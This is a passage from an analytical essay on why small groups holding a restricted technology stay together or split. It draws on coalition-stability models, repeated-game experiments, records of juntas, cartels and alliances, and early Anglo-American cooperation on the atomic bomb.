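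When members are nearly equal, so that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one, stable groups in the model have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on. A group of two is unstable because one member will be slightly stronger and can remove the other. A group of three is stable because any pair that removed the third member would itself be unstable. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because some stable trio has more than half the power. Seven is the next stable size because no trio within it has more than half. By the same reasoning, each stable size is twice the previous one plus one.

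The sequence changes if powers are exactly equal. A pair is then stable because neither member outweighs the other, but any two members of a trio can safely remove the third. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) describes an oligarchy that excludes members by majority vote and finds that its stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A council that gives each member one vote and abides by the result resembles the equal case, while a junta whose members rely on their own troops resembles the unequal one. But it is worrying that an arbitrarily small difference in strength can decide whether pairs or trios survive.

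An earlier version of the 2008 paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), predicts that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Egorov and Sonin also say that the model fits research on African governments, whose ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion. This finding counts against the idea that one faction usually takes everything, but it only weakly supports the model, since other theories also predict broad coalitions and the research does not test the sequence of sizes.

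### Patience

A, B and C hold together only if they care about what happens after the first removal. Suppose they divide a prize in every period, two of them can remove the third today, and the stronger of those two can remove the weaker in the next period. B invites A to help remove C. A gets about 43 percent of the prize today and nothing afterwards if it accepts, or 25 percent in every period if it refuses.

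With a discount factor of δ, refusing is worth 0.25/(1−δ). A refuses if this is at least 3/7, which gives

δ ≥ 5/12, or about 0.42.

B's offer to A to join against C is the most tempting that any member of the trio can receive. A accepts if its discount factor is below 0.42, and B then removes A. When C makes the offer, the threshold is only 0.33 for A and 0.25 for B. Short-sighted members therefore do end up under one-man rule, as Tullock said.

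The threshold is lower than the 0.5 in the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma, and patience restrains A for a different reason. A holds back because its accomplice would turn on it, not because C would retaliate, since C would be gone.

Most governments probably care enough about the future to meet this threshold, but a junta that expects to lose power soon might not. If A normally has a discount factor of 0.9 but sees a 60 percent chance that outsiders will overthrow the junta before the next period, its effective discount factor falls to 0.36. The outside threat then makes the group more likely to split.

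### A technology that changes the balance

Whether a technology breaks up the trio depends on who gains power from it and how much. If it raises C's power from 5 to 8, C outweighs A and B combined and rules alone. If it raises B's power from 4 to 4.5, no member can safely remove another, so all three stay. B's share rises from 33 to 36 percent, and the others' shares fall slightly.

A member can rule alone only if its power exceeds the combined power of the other two. C's power would have to grow by more than 40 percent, B's would have to more than double, and A's would have to more than triple. C could also rule alone without gaining any power if A's fell below 1.

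These calculations treat the change as a surprise. Suppose instead that everyone can see that C's power will reach 8 in the next period. If A waits, it gets 25 percent of today's prize, and C then removes it. If A joins B against C today, it gets 43 percent. It gets nothing later in either case, so it accepts B's offer however patient it is, and B ends up ruling alone.

A group that could have survived indefinitely may break up before the new technology has changed any member's power. This resembles Fearon's account of preventive war. The others eliminate the rising member, C, first, so C has a strong reason to hide its progress or to halt it in a way the others can verify.

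### Uncertain power

The model assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, which seems especially doubtful for secret technologies. A stays out of a plot with B because it knows that B would win the second round. Suppose instead that neither is sure who would win. If both are patient and together they are certain to defeat C, A gains from the plot whenever its chance of beating B afterwards is more than 25 percent, the share it would give up. B gains whenever its own chance is more than 33 percent. Both would therefore join if A's chance were between 25 and 67 percent.

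The range is wide, so the trio's stability depends heavily on A being fairly sure it would lose. Risk aversion would narrow the range, because someone who expects the loser to die might well refuse a gamble that looks good on average.

Riker expected uncertainty to have a different effect, making coalitions larger than necessary. Damiani describes an example with 101 players in which two loyal blocs of 48 compete for five independents, and a bloc needs three of them for a majority. If its leaders cannot tell who will accept, they do better to make offers to four or five. Damiani points out that Riker did not work this out mathematically or explain why the leaders would not simply make better offers to three. Still, both effects could be real. Holders who are unsure of their strength may recruit extra partners for safety, and may also be more willing to gamble on a plot.

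### Power that does not add up

Adding up powers makes sense for troops but much less for knowledge. If A, B and C all have versions of the same technology, a group may be only as strong as its best version. A and B together then have a power of 4 rather than 7, and C can rule alone.

Some capabilities are instead useless without each other. Suppose that A controls the only supply of a material and B has the only people who can use it. A and B form a stable pair because neither can remove the other without making its own capability useless. If together they still outweigh C, they can remove C without either fearing that the other will turn on it next. A treaty that truly bound A and B would have the same effect. In this model, close ties between two holders can therefore endanger the third.

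A rule that makes removal harder can backfire for the same reason. Suppose a group needs 60 percent of the power to remove the rest, rather than just over half. B and C have 75 percent, so they can remove A. C then has only 56 percent of the remaining power, too little to remove B. The pair is stable, and A has lost the protection it had under majority rule. All three are safe again only if the requirement is at least 75 percent. If a higher requirement represents an advantage for defenders, a moderate advantage might split a group that a very large one would preserve.

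The survivors' relative strength also has to stay the same after a removal. In Egorov and Sonin's version, the survivors divide the victim's power in proportion to their own, so B still outweighs A after they remove C. But if A's men seized C's arsenal, A would have 8 and B would have 4. B would then be foolish to help remove C, unless it expected to seize the arsenal first.

Finally, the model treats removal as permanent. Acemoglu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they describe relaxing it as one of the main challenges for later work. The assumption is reasonable for a junta that kills its rivals but less so for an alliance, because a state that loses access to a partner's technology may still have its scientists and factories and use them to build its own version, as Britain did after the war.

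## Laboratory experiments on small groups with a reason to cheat

To find out how often people cooperate when the models say they could, experimenters pay them to play the games and count.

### What makes pairs cooperate

Researchers simulate the discount factor by having a computer decide at random whether a game continues, so a 90 percent chance of another round represents a discount factor of 0.9.

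In an early test by Roth and Murnighan (1978), first-round cooperation rose only modestly, from 19 to 36 percent, as the chance of another round rose from about 10 to 90 percent. But their subjects played just one game under each condition, against a pre-programmed opponent. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, most of whom came from later experiments in which people played many games and learned from them. It then estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

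| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperated about half the time and gave little weight to whether they would meet again, while experienced players gave it a lot of weight. Holders of a restricted technology rarely get 15 attempts at sharing it, so their early behaviour may not follow their incentives as closely as the models assume.

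People cooperate more often when the threat of punishment is strong enough to sustain cooperation, but many still defect. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent of players cooperated in the first round when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent when it was not.

One likely reason is that players are unsure what their partner will do. They therefore worry about the sucker's payoff, S, which does not appear in the basic condition for cooperation. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the partner will follow grim trigger or always defect. Grim trigger is then the better choice only if

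δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stricter condition raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. If S is −10 instead of 0, the stricter condition requires 0.87, while the basic condition still requires 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that 63 percent of players cooperated by the fifteenth game when the stricter condition held, and 20 percent when it did not.

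Even the stricter condition did not guarantee a cooperative majority. Cooperation was highest when it made sense even for a player who seriously doubted the partner. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an S of 0, cooperating makes sense if the player sees at least a 6 percent chance that the partner will follow grim trigger. With an S of −10, that threshold rises to 41 percent. A holder that could lose its independence if betrayed therefore needs much more trust than a firm that could lose a month's sales.

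Cooperation also tends to collapse near the last round when players know which round that is. The evidence is mixed on whether a known ending makes people less cooperative from the start. Dal Bó found that it did in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lugovskyy and colleagues found no such effect when groups paid into a common pool.

### Larger groups and the value of talking

Pairs collude more easily than larger groups when members cannot talk. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, studied markets in which each firm chooses how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price. All firms can gain if they all produce less, but each is tempted to produce more. Two firms managed some collusion, while three tended to produce about as much as the one-shot Nash equilibrium predicts. Groups of four or five never colluded.

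Extra time does not seem to help larger groups sustain collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs gradually became more collusive, but none of the four-firm groups became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several other experiments in which smaller groups colluded more, but in one of them the difference between two and three firms was not statistically significant among subjects who were managers.

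Results change considerably when group members can talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had 168 students play firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers. Firms that tied for the lowest price split the sales. If four firms agreed to charge 100, each earned a quarter of the profit, but any of them could take nearly all of it for one period by charging 99.

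In the main experiment, groups spent 29 periods setting prices without communicating. For another 24 periods, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each decision, but nobody could enforce their agreements.

| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Discount factor needed to sustain collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
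| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.875 |

The theory fits these results poorly. After period 20 of each phase, the chance of another period was five in six. In theory, that was high enough for groups of four to sustain a high price without talking, but they didn't. Groups of eight should have been unable to sustain a high price even when they could talk, yet they kept prices at about the level that pairs reached without talking.

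The messages suggest that talking helped firms to choose a plan and recover from cheating. In five groups the firms took turns to charge the lowest price, and nobody broke these arrangements. In 19 other cases, every firm had been charging 100 when somebody cheated by charging 99. In eight of these cases, the group prevented a further fall in price in the next period, sometimes after an apology.

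Forgiveness did not always work, though. One group of eight charged 100 for 12 periods before a firm cut its price to 99. Another member threatened a price war, the cheat apologised and everyone agreed to go back to 100. The same firm cheated again in the next period, and others joined in over the two periods after that. Two firms finally cut their prices to zero as punishment, but cooperation never recovered. The cheats may have learned from the delay that the threats were empty.

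The benefits of talking also continued after groups could no longer talk. Six groups of four talked first and then had to stop. In the silent phase they still kept an average price of 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. The difference is very large, but with so few groups it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Groups that went through two silent phases showed no comparable improvement, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

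This supports Myerson's argument for a council, although the council in his model also gives members the means to punish a leader. A forum without that power might still help holders agree on what counts as cheating and settle disputes. Groups of four gained most from talking, because they did badly without it but could still agree when they were able to talk. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, point out that firms that can easily collude without talking have less reason to set up a cartel. Records of real cartels may therefore understate how well the smallest groups cooperate.

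A group of two may find it easy to coordinate and still be dangerous for its weaker member. The pairs that succeeded in these experiments were firms with equal power that could not remove each other, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger member of an unequal pair removes the weaker.

### Patience when power is shifting

A longer future should make cooperation easier when members' power is stable, but it can make cooperation harder when one member is growing stronger. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future*, using Fearon's model of preventive war.

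Tingley recruited 72 students. Half played with a 70 percent chance of another round and half with a 30 percent chance. In each pair, one player (A) offered the other (B) a share of a prize worth one point per round. If B rejected the offer, both lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for that round and all later ones. B had a 70 percent chance of winning in the first round, but only 30 percent from the second round onwards.

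B is therefore the declining member. The table compares what B could expect from fighting immediately with the best peace A could offer, and shows how often B rejected generous first-round offers once players had some experience.

| Chance of another round | Value of fighting | Value of the best peace | Model's prediction | Offers of 0.7 or more that B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.13 | 1.56 | B rejects any offer | 61% |
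| 30% | 0.80 | 1.07 | B accepts about 0.73 or more | 35% |

B turned down generous offers far more often when the coming loss of power was likely to matter, which is good evidence that the commitment problem affects real behaviour. The result for offers of all sizes is weaker. B rejected 63 percent with the longer future and 51 percent with the shorter one, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

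Players needed time to see the problem. They met 11 opponents in turn and then played the whole series again. The overall rejection rates were almost identical in the first series, at 54 and 55 percent, and the predicted difference appeared only in the second.

The model also fails to predict much of what players did. With the shorter future, A could have avoided a fight by offering 0.73, but the average offer was 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second. Many of the fights happened because A offered too little, not because no acceptable offer existed. With the longer future, B accepted 39 percent of the generous offers that B should have refused under the model. Perhaps some players did not work out what would happen later, or disliked turning down most of the prize.

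Advising holders to build a long-term relationship could therefore backfire if one member expects to fall far behind, because that member has more to lose from a long future in which its partner sets the terms.

### Large stakes and votes to remove people

On the British game show *Golden Balls*, four contestants started each episode with balls that contained either a cash amount or the word "killer". They could see some of each other's balls but had to rely on one another's word about the rest. The contestants voted out two of the four before the "split or steal" final. The balls of those who survived the votes determined the jackpot, and any killer ball drawn in a later round cut the running total to a tenth.

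Van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants mostly tried to remove whoever was showing the worst balls. The cash balls that survived the voting were worth £6,775 on average, compared with £5,654 for all those drawn. Voting this way resembles excluding the partner who contributes least. But each person had one vote, so nobody had to fear that a strong ally would dominate the next round.

Finalists whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split the jackpot. The effect is large, though only 28 finalists were in this position. Finalists did not punish opponents who had lied about their hidden balls, perhaps because a lie told to everybody felt less personal than a vote.

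Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't. Yet finalists who received a promise were no more likely to split in return. Talking worked much better in the price experiments, where firms could see whether the others had kept their word and respond in the next period.

The show also makes it harder to say what counts as a large stake. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73 percent of finalists split it, although £500 is more than most laboratory subjects could win. Contestants seem to have compared the jackpot with what it might have been. In early episodes, for a given actual jackpot, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. Holders may likewise judge a technology by the advantage they had hoped for, which outsiders would struggle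 to measure.

Agreeing on unequal shares is another difficulty. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied a game show in which three people had to divide a large jackpot into three unequal shares. Contestants who had contributed more claimed larger shares, made fewer concessions and took home more. Those who announced that they would not back down did well relative to the others, but did not take home more money in absolute terms. Past contributions seem to shape what people think they are owed, even when the rules give larger contributors no extra power.

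### Language models as players

Holders may come to delegate some of their bargaining to AI. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten-round, two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but if the other player defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, much like a player using grim trigger. It did worse in games where the players' best course was to take turns getting their preferred outcome.

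GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, and it coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. An unforgiving negotiator could end a partnership between holders of the technology over one false alarm.

These models are several generations behind the frontier AI of late 2026, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a current model would bargain. Their sensitivity to instructions is probably more useful evidence, because it suggests that whoever writes an AI negotiator's instructions could affect whether it forgives a partner.

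### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the human subjects were students playing for small sums. Average earnings were about £14 in the price experiments and between $17 and $24 in Tingley's, for about an hour's work. Even the largest jackpot on *Golden Balls*, £100,150, is tiny compared with the value of controlling a state or a weapon.

The players were also strangers, and in the laboratory they were anonymous. Members of a junta may have known each other for decades and can judge who is likely to keep a promise. They also have old grudges, and the behaviour of contestants who had survived an opponent's vote suggests that grudges matter. It isn't obvious whether familiarity would make holders more cooperative overall.

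Another difference is how much a defector can win. A firm that undercut its partners gained one period's profit, and the others could retaliate in the next. Tingley's lottery and the *Golden Balls* final let one player take everything, but the loser leaves unharmed. In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, players can vote to eliminate one another under rules based on the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which is closer to conditions in a junta. But elimination costs a player only money, so even this design cannot reproduce the fear that might lead a real junta member to strike first.

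## The statistical record of juntas, cartels and alliances

Political scientists have recorded how hundreds of dictators lost power in regimes where rivals could imprison or kill each other. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish what happened in 303 of those cases.

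| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether the insiders were soldiers, ministers or members of the leader's inner circle. He leaves out leaders who died naturally or who left through an election, a hereditary succession or a ruling body's vote. McGovern (2016) reports in *Dictators Who Dominate* that roughly two thirds of all the dictators in Svolik's data fell by non-constitutional means. Insiders therefore overthrew about 45 percent of all dictators.

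The finding does not depend on one researcher's judgements. Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, use a different dataset that goes back to 1875. Excluding foreign interventions, they attribute 75 percent of irregular changes of leader in autocracies to elite coups. Svolik's figure would be 71 percent on the same basis.

But these are counts of leaders, and a group can survive the removal of its leader. In Myerson's model, the group holds together because the captains can bring down a ruler who cheats. To see how often groups themselves break up, we need data on regimes.

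### How long juntas last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. A regime ends when a different group takes over. It continues if one general replaces another from the same inner circle, but usually ends if a coup transfers power to officers from a different ethnic group.

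By this definition, only about 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime. In the rest, the ruling group stayed in power after its leader left.

Military regimes were the most fragile. Each year, their leaders had a 16 to 20 percent chance of losing power, and the regimes themselves had about a 13 percent chance of ending. For monarchies, the chances were about 5 and 2 percent. If these rates stayed constant, half of all military regimes would end within five years and half of all monarchies within about 34. Ruling parties often survived the loss of a leader, while personal dictatorships tended to fall with the dictator.

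A 13 percent annual risk makes a junta's members less patient, but perhaps not by enough to explain why juntas break up. It would cut a discount factor of 0.95 to about 0.83, which is still high enough to sustain cooperation in the basic repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not when the temptation to defect is four times as large. Impatience may therefore matter if a defector could gain control of the state.

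The deal is also fragile because many people can break it. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) points out that any officer who commands a few hundred troops might be able to oust the leader. The leader can reassure the other officers by retiring from active duty, which gives up some control over their careers, and by letting them run ministries and the security services. In return, they have to promise that their own subordinates will not rebel, which they can do only if the army is disciplined rather than divided.

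Brazil's military ruled for 21 years, from 1964 to 1985, and negotiated a new president every few years. In Chile, by contrast, Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions for 16 years, which allowed him to build a loyal force. A group that holds a restricted technology could follow either pattern. A government's promise of secrecy is unreliable if it cannot control its own laboratories, and a member who controls promotions in a joint project may gradually take control of the project.

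Juntas also end early because their members can return to military life. Officers value the army's unity, and when politics threatens to divide it they often negotiate a return to the barracks. Geddes and colleagues note that military regimes tend to end peacefully and give way to democracy. A short-lived junta has therefore not necessarily failed, since its members may have preserved the unity they cared about most. Companies that share an AI model could similarly end the arrangement and carry on with their other business, but partners whose security depends on a weapon have no such alternative.

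The way researchers classify regimes makes the record harder to interpret. Geddes and colleagues call a regime military if other officers can still constrain the leader, and personal if he has escaped their control, perhaps by jailing or killing them. They give each regime one label for its whole life, so Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi began as chairman of a council of 12 officers and ended as sole ruler, appears as a personal dictatorship rather than a junta that one member captured.

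This hides some of the failures that matter most to holders. It also makes juntas look shorter-lived, because some of the longest-lasting regimes that began as juntas are in another category. The number of cases also depends heavily on the definition. Geddes and colleagues count 575 years of military rule across all countries between 1946 and 2008, while a dataset that includes every dictatorship led by a military officer has 1,737.

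After losing power, 69 percent of personal dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent of the leaders of party regimes. For most types of regime, the risk was higher when the regime fell along with its leader. If the group survives, former allies rather than enemies decide what happens to the leader, so even a leader who expects to be replaced has some reason to preserve the group.

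### When a plot fails

About half of the 491 coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024). Plotters presumably act when they think their chances are good, so attempts made at random times would probably succeed less often.

A failed coup can increase the power of the leader the plotters wanted to limit. Gaddafi's council kept largely the same 12 members until 1975, when some joined army officers in an unsuccessful coup. He cut the council to five members, then abolished it in 1977. He also began to fill sensitive army and security posts with men from his tribe, and later from his family.

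In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin tested whether dictators typically gain personal power after surviving a coup attempt, using 139 failed coups and data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. They scored each leader's personal power from 0 to 1 by combining eight indicators, such as whether the leader controlled the security services or promoted officers for loyalty. Scores rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the leader survived one.

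In Timoneda and colleagues' model, the score rises from about 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after a failed coup. It had fallen slightly beforehand, so these plots were not generally a response to a recent, visible power grab. Most of the increase came from greater control over the security forces. Purges were only part of this, since the effect remained when officer purges were excluded from the measure.

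A failed coup exposes disloyal allies to the leader and makes the rest afraid to object. Attacks by outsiders also frighten leaders, but they do not expose traitors in the inner circle. Neither failed assassinations nor the outbreak of civil war led to a rise in leaders' personal power similar to the one after failed coups.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The estimated increase over the rest of a leader's time in office is only about 0.04 to 0.06 once the model includes other factors, and is at best significant at the 10 percent level. Leaders who survive coups may also have been stronger to begin with in ways the index does not measure. Timoneda and colleagues reply that coups often fail through bad luck or incompetence, which would mean that survivors differ less from other leaders.

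In repeated-game models, a member who punishes a cheat loses some points for a while, but a junta member who tries and fails may lose everything and leave the others less able to restrain the leader next time. Leaders who break the terms seem to run less risk. Zhu counts 110 attempts by leaders since 1945 to stay in office after they were supposed to hand over power, and 87 succeeded. Those leaders also tended to last longer than leaders who came to power in a coup.

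Few leaders last as long as Gaddafi did. McGovern reports that the median dictator in Svolik's data lasted three and a half years, and that about one in ten lasted 20 years or more. She argues that purging allies raises the risk of a coup in the short term but makes the leader much safer if the purge succeeds.

### Whether councils and parties help

Allies might not need to risk a coup so often if they could see what the leader was doing. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler who claims to have nothing to share may be facing a real crisis or may be lying. A council or legislature lets the allies check which is true. Without one, they cannot tell and have to threaten a rebellion every time the ruler makes the claim.

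Suppose that a ruler owes the allies half of the benefits of ruling, that crises occur in 30 percent of periods and that a rebellion would succeed half the time. The ruler keeps the bargain only if the discount factor is at least 0.83 without a council, or at least 0.74 with one. But if the ruler grows stronger and a rebellion would succeed only a quarter of the time, the threshold with a council rises to 0.85, so the allies' loss of power more than offsets the benefit of the council.

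To test the theory, Boix and Svolik used data on legislatures in dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. They found that leaders with a legislature lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. They counted the end of a leader's tenure as a breakdown of power-sharing. This measure is awkward for studying holders of a restricted technology, since a long tenure can also mean that a leader has crushed everyone else.

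The data cover elected legislatures, not the small ruling councils that most resemble a group of holders, and evidence from a parliament of several hundred people may be of little use in understanding a committee of five. Boix and Svolik acknowledge that the data leave out such councils, and also that large datasets give only a rough idea of whether a body's rules are followed in practice.

It is also unclear whether the legislatures caused the longer tenures. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), a review of three books on ruling parties, discusses two schools of thought in which authoritarian institutions merely reflect deeper political and economic relationships. If so, leaders who already had a stable bargain with their allies would both last longer and be more willing to have a legislature.

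Boix and Svolik's own results give some support to this worry, because legislatures did not appear at random. A dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one each year, compared with 1 in 28 for a dictator whose country exported a single product. Boix and Svolik think that a ruler who controls one valuable export needs fewer allies. A simple comparison could also understate how much institutions help, if the strongest leaders last longest and rarely build them.

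Mexico's history shows how hard it is to separate the effect of institutions from that of the balance of power. The country had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, or about one every nine months. In 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles brought the main political factions into a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled and failed, and after that there were no more insurrections. Presidents came to hand over power peacefully every six years. But the balance of power had changed as well as the institutions, because by the time Calles founded the party, no remaining strongman could easily seize the presidency.

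The Soviet Politburo is a cleaner comparison because its formal rules hardly changed. It worked as a collective leadership until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, then became an instrument of his personal rule. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues began holding about 40 formal meetings a year in another body, with set agendas. This fits Boix and Svolik's view that a council does little for members who cannot remove the leader.

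### Cartels

Cartel members, like companies sharing a technology, are rivals who benefit from an agreement that no court will enforce. This makes them a closer comparison than junta members, except that they cannot kill each other. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a survey of earlier studies, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for a decade or more. Dictators' tenures are similarly uneven.

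Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels had more trouble with new firms entering the market and with adjusting their agreements when conditions changed than with cheating, which was not the main cause of breakdown. If groups that control a restricted technology are like cartels, they may be in more danger from an outsider who develops the same technology, or from a deal that no longer fits their members' strengths, than from a secret betrayal.

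Their later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), examined 81 international cartels that competition authorities had caught. It distinguished cartels that the authorities ended from those that died naturally, through causes such as cheating or new entrants. Law enforcement ended most of the 81. Cartels that planned to compensate members when sales departed from the agreed shares were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to die naturally.

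This is a reason to be cautious about relying on punishment, which the models depend on heavily. It does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel whose members retaliate is probably already in trouble. Still, it is consistent with Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets, where some groups recovered from cheating by talking and others never recovered from a price war.

Estimating the average lifespan of cartels only from those that were caught can produce a large error. Suppose that half of all cartels collapse after one year and half would last ten, and that the authorities catch 10 percent of the active ones each year. They would catch 10 percent of the short-lived cartels but about 65 percent of the long-lived ones, so nearly nine in ten of the cartels in the court records would be long-lived. But getting caught also cuts a cartel short, and the most secretive ones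 may never appear in the records, so the overall direction of the error is uncertain.

The most important difference between cartels and groups of holders is probably how the state treats them. Authorities try to break up cartels and often offer leniency to the first member who confesses. But a government may want a group of holders to stay together and keep its secrets, in which case cartel records would overstate the risk of a member going to the authorities.

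### Alliances and nuclear suppliers

Allied states can seriously harm each other by staying out of a war. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), found that states kept their promises only about half the time in wars between 1816 and 2003 that triggered an alliance treaty. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards.

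These figures cover only alliances that were tested by war, so they are weaker evidence about the average alliance than they seem. An aggressor is more likely to attack a state whose allies look unreliable, so credible alliances may deter attack and never be tested. That could explain some of the fall after 1945, since the strongest Cold War alliances did not have to fight the war they were designed for.

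A promise to fight also differs from a promise to keep a secret. An ally that stays out of a war avoids immediate and possibly enormous losses, whereas a holder who keeps a secret gives up only a potential gain. The record of broken wartime promises is therefore a poor guide to how often partners will leak, though it suggests that a signed treaty is not enough when compliance is a heavy burden.

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig examined why states sometimes give sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb. He counted help designing or building a weapon, transfers of weapons-grade material, and help building plants to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, but not help with ordinary power reactors. Sensitive help was rare, with fewer than 20 supplier–recipient pairs in the second half of the twentieth century.

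Kroenig found that states were less likely to give nuclear help to a country over which they could project military power. Such a state loses more than a weaker one when the country gets the bomb, because it can no longer threaten or invade it as freely. States were also more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help any country if they depended on a superpower for protection.

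This implies that members of the same group can differ widely in how much they want to keep a secret. The strongest holder gains most from restriction, while a weaker one may welcome a new possessor who would constrain a common rival. The strongest can respond by making the others depend on it, but Kroenig's data cannot show whether dependence prevented transfers or whether dependent states had less to offer.

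There are so few cases that reclassifying one or two transfers could change the estimates. Secret transfers that nobody discovered also appear in the data as restraint. Kroenig studied help to outsiders, not whether nuclear states kept their promises to each other, so his findings are more relevant to leaks and sales than to exclusion.

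## Case histories: states that shared work on the atomic bomb

In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States stopped sharing work on the atomic bomb with Britain, and the Soviet Union stopped sharing it with China. In both cases the weaker partner built a bomb anyway. The United States and Britain later resumed their partnership, but the Soviet Union and China did not.

### Britain's lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré scientists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. The Maud Committee, made up of senior British scientists, took up the idea, and its report of July 1941 set out the steps for building a bomb. By September, Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the plan. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the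 first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

The Americans were working on uranium too, but with less urgency. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, at first wondered whether the research was worth continuing. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead.

They also had a more lasting worry. Lord Cherwell, the physicist whose advice Churchill trusted most, had warned him that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was averse to "putting myself completely at his mercy". He therefore advised against pressing the Americans to take on the work. As in Fearon's model, their goodwill, which he did not doubt, would not have solved the problem.

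Britain probably lost its best chance of good terms when it turned Roosevelt down. The Maud report had suggested that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943, but a year after the report Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset". Meanwhile, the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

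### The cut-off and the Quebec Agreement

In mid-1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share information without restriction, but they did not put the agreement in writing. As the International Churchill Society points out, this let the Americans running the project be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be. They were soon telling the British very little.

Conant argued that secrecy would be easier to control if all further information stayed in the United States. He and Bush also suspected that Britain was interested less in winning the war with the bomb than in scientific and commercial prestige afterwards, according to Restricted Data's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). The British feared that they would end the war without the technology they had helped start developing. Churchill complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special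 Assistant (Hopkins)* (February 1943) that the American War Department wanted to know about British experiments while refusing to reveal anything about its own.

By now the United States had the money, the plants and most of the bargaining power. Britain's main asset was Churchill's influence over Roosevelt. Bush thought he had persuaded Roosevelt to keep the British out, but by mid-1943 Churchill had won the president over.

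The two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Its main terms were:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would pass information about the project to third parties.
- Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but a joint committee would decide case by case what to share about building and running large plants.
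- The American president would decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

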